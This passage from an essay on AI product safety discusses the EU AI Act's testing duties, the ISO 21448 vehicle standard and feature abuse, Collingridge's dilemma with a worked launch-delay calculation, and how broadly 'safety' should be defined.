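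The recital adds that the instructions for use should include foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. This helps an employer who reads the instructions before buying a system, but it would have done little for McGee, who already knew he was supposed to watch the road.

Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand. In principle, a provider has to decide what result would count as a failure before it sees the data. But the Act leaves the choice of thresholds to providers and technical standards.

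These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected. High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. A general companion chatbot doesn't obviously fall into either group, so its developer might never have to carry out this analysis.

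### The vehicle standard ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, gives carmakers more detailed guidance. It covers cars that do something dangerous even though nothing has broken, because the design can't cope with the situation, such as when a working camera can't see through glare. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting a driver-assistance system too much.

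The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer redesigns the car to deal with known hazards, then searches for unknown ones in simulation and on real roads until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This suits people's behaviour well because the developer has to look for surprises, although no search can prove that none are left.

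ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. The standard covers a driver who reaches for a dropped phone, but it may not cover one who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor. This exclusion is awkward for a safety claim because, if thousands of drivers use the weight, the carmaker can foresee it as easily as the dropped phone, and a crash does the same harm to the person hit whether or not the misuse was deliberate. A carmaker that follows the standard should therefore analyse common forms of abuse separately.

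### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a developer willing to run every test has to decide when to launch. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee. Later the effects are clear, but the technology is harder to change because people and businesses have come to depend on it. Weidinger and colleagues call this Collingridge's dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in the early 1980s.

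Before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI could have changed the model's personality without upsetting anyone, but it had little evidence of how attached people would become. By August 2025, it had that evidence but could no longer change the personality without upsetting users. This is a reason to test before launch, when a bad result is easier to act on.

The main argument against waiting is that developers learn from releasing products. No trial could have taught Waymo as much about road users as hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Weidinger and colleagues also accept that the dilemma is less severe for software, because a company can update it after release. Gradual release is a good answer when the company measures the harm and can reverse it. But an update can't bring back somebody who has died or remove every copy of a sexualised picture, and bystanders never agreed to take part. For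 harms like those, the company should learn as much as it can with volunteers.

Delay also has a cost, because people go without a useful product. If driverless taxis really do cause 91 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, then holding them back for six months means injuries that they would have prevented. A company can compare this cost with the harm that a trial might avoid. Let q be the chance that the product is harmful, h the harm it would then do each month, and T the number of months before the company noticed and withdrew it. Let b be the monthly benefit of the product if it is safe, and m the length of the trial in months. If the trial reliably detects a harmful product, waiting is worthwhile when

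q × h × T > (1 − q) × b × m

Suppose the trial takes six months, a harmful product would stay on sale for a year, and the harm h equals the benefit b. Waiting is then worthwhile if 12q is greater than 6(1 − q), which means the chance of harm, q, is above one third. If the harm is five times the benefit, the threshold falls to 1 in 11. If, in that case, the company would notice the harm within a month, the threshold rises to 6 in 11.

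Good monitoring after launch can therefore replace some testing before it, but only if the company is measuring the right thing. The calculation also adds up benefits and harms as though the same people received both, which wasn't true of the women in Grok's pictures.

### Users' responsibility and the scope of safety

Some people object that adults are free to ride motorcycles, play video games for 35 hours a week or talk to a chatbot every night, and should answer for those choices themselves. A developer that tried to prevent every bad decision, they argue, would treat users like children. This objection is persuasive when the risk falls on the user and the user understands it. In such cases a clear warning may be enough, and a company shouldn't withhold a companion chatbot merely because some users' friends will think they are too fond of it.

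Users can take responsibility only for risks they can recognise. Dobbe argues that a developer who knows how a system tends to fail in use can foresee the harm better than an ordinary user can, and shouldn't leave that user to prevent it. When someone else is harmed, the user's consent doesn't help the victim.

Another worry is that "safety" now covers too much. Weidinger and colleagues' survey lists harms ranging from information about dangerous biological agents to AI-generated art that makes artistic styles more alike. Dobbe connects AI safety with climate change, inequality and the health of democracy. If all of these are safety problems, a company with ten safety researchers may spend their time on minor ones, or use good results on offensive language to distract from bad results on weapons. People who think a complaint is about politics or taste may also stop taking safety warnings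 seriously.

Weidinger and colleagues reply that the same systems create both everyday and extreme risks, so researchers can study them within a shared framework. This is reasonable for research, where a broad list of risks does little harm, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to delay a launch, who needs to know which results are serious enough to stop it.

Going back to a narrow definition of safety would be worse. One limited to technical faults would exclude harm caused when a driver trusts a working system too much, and one limited to catastrophes would exclude a single suicide. It makes more sense to base launch requirements on how severe the harm is, how likely it is and whether the victims accepted the risk, regardless of whether a machine or a person went wrong first. By that standard, a game character that swears shouldn't delay a launch for six months, but a chatbot that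 gives dangerous replies to suicidal users should. A developer can still measure and publish a product's effects on artistic style or energy use without making them conditions for launch.
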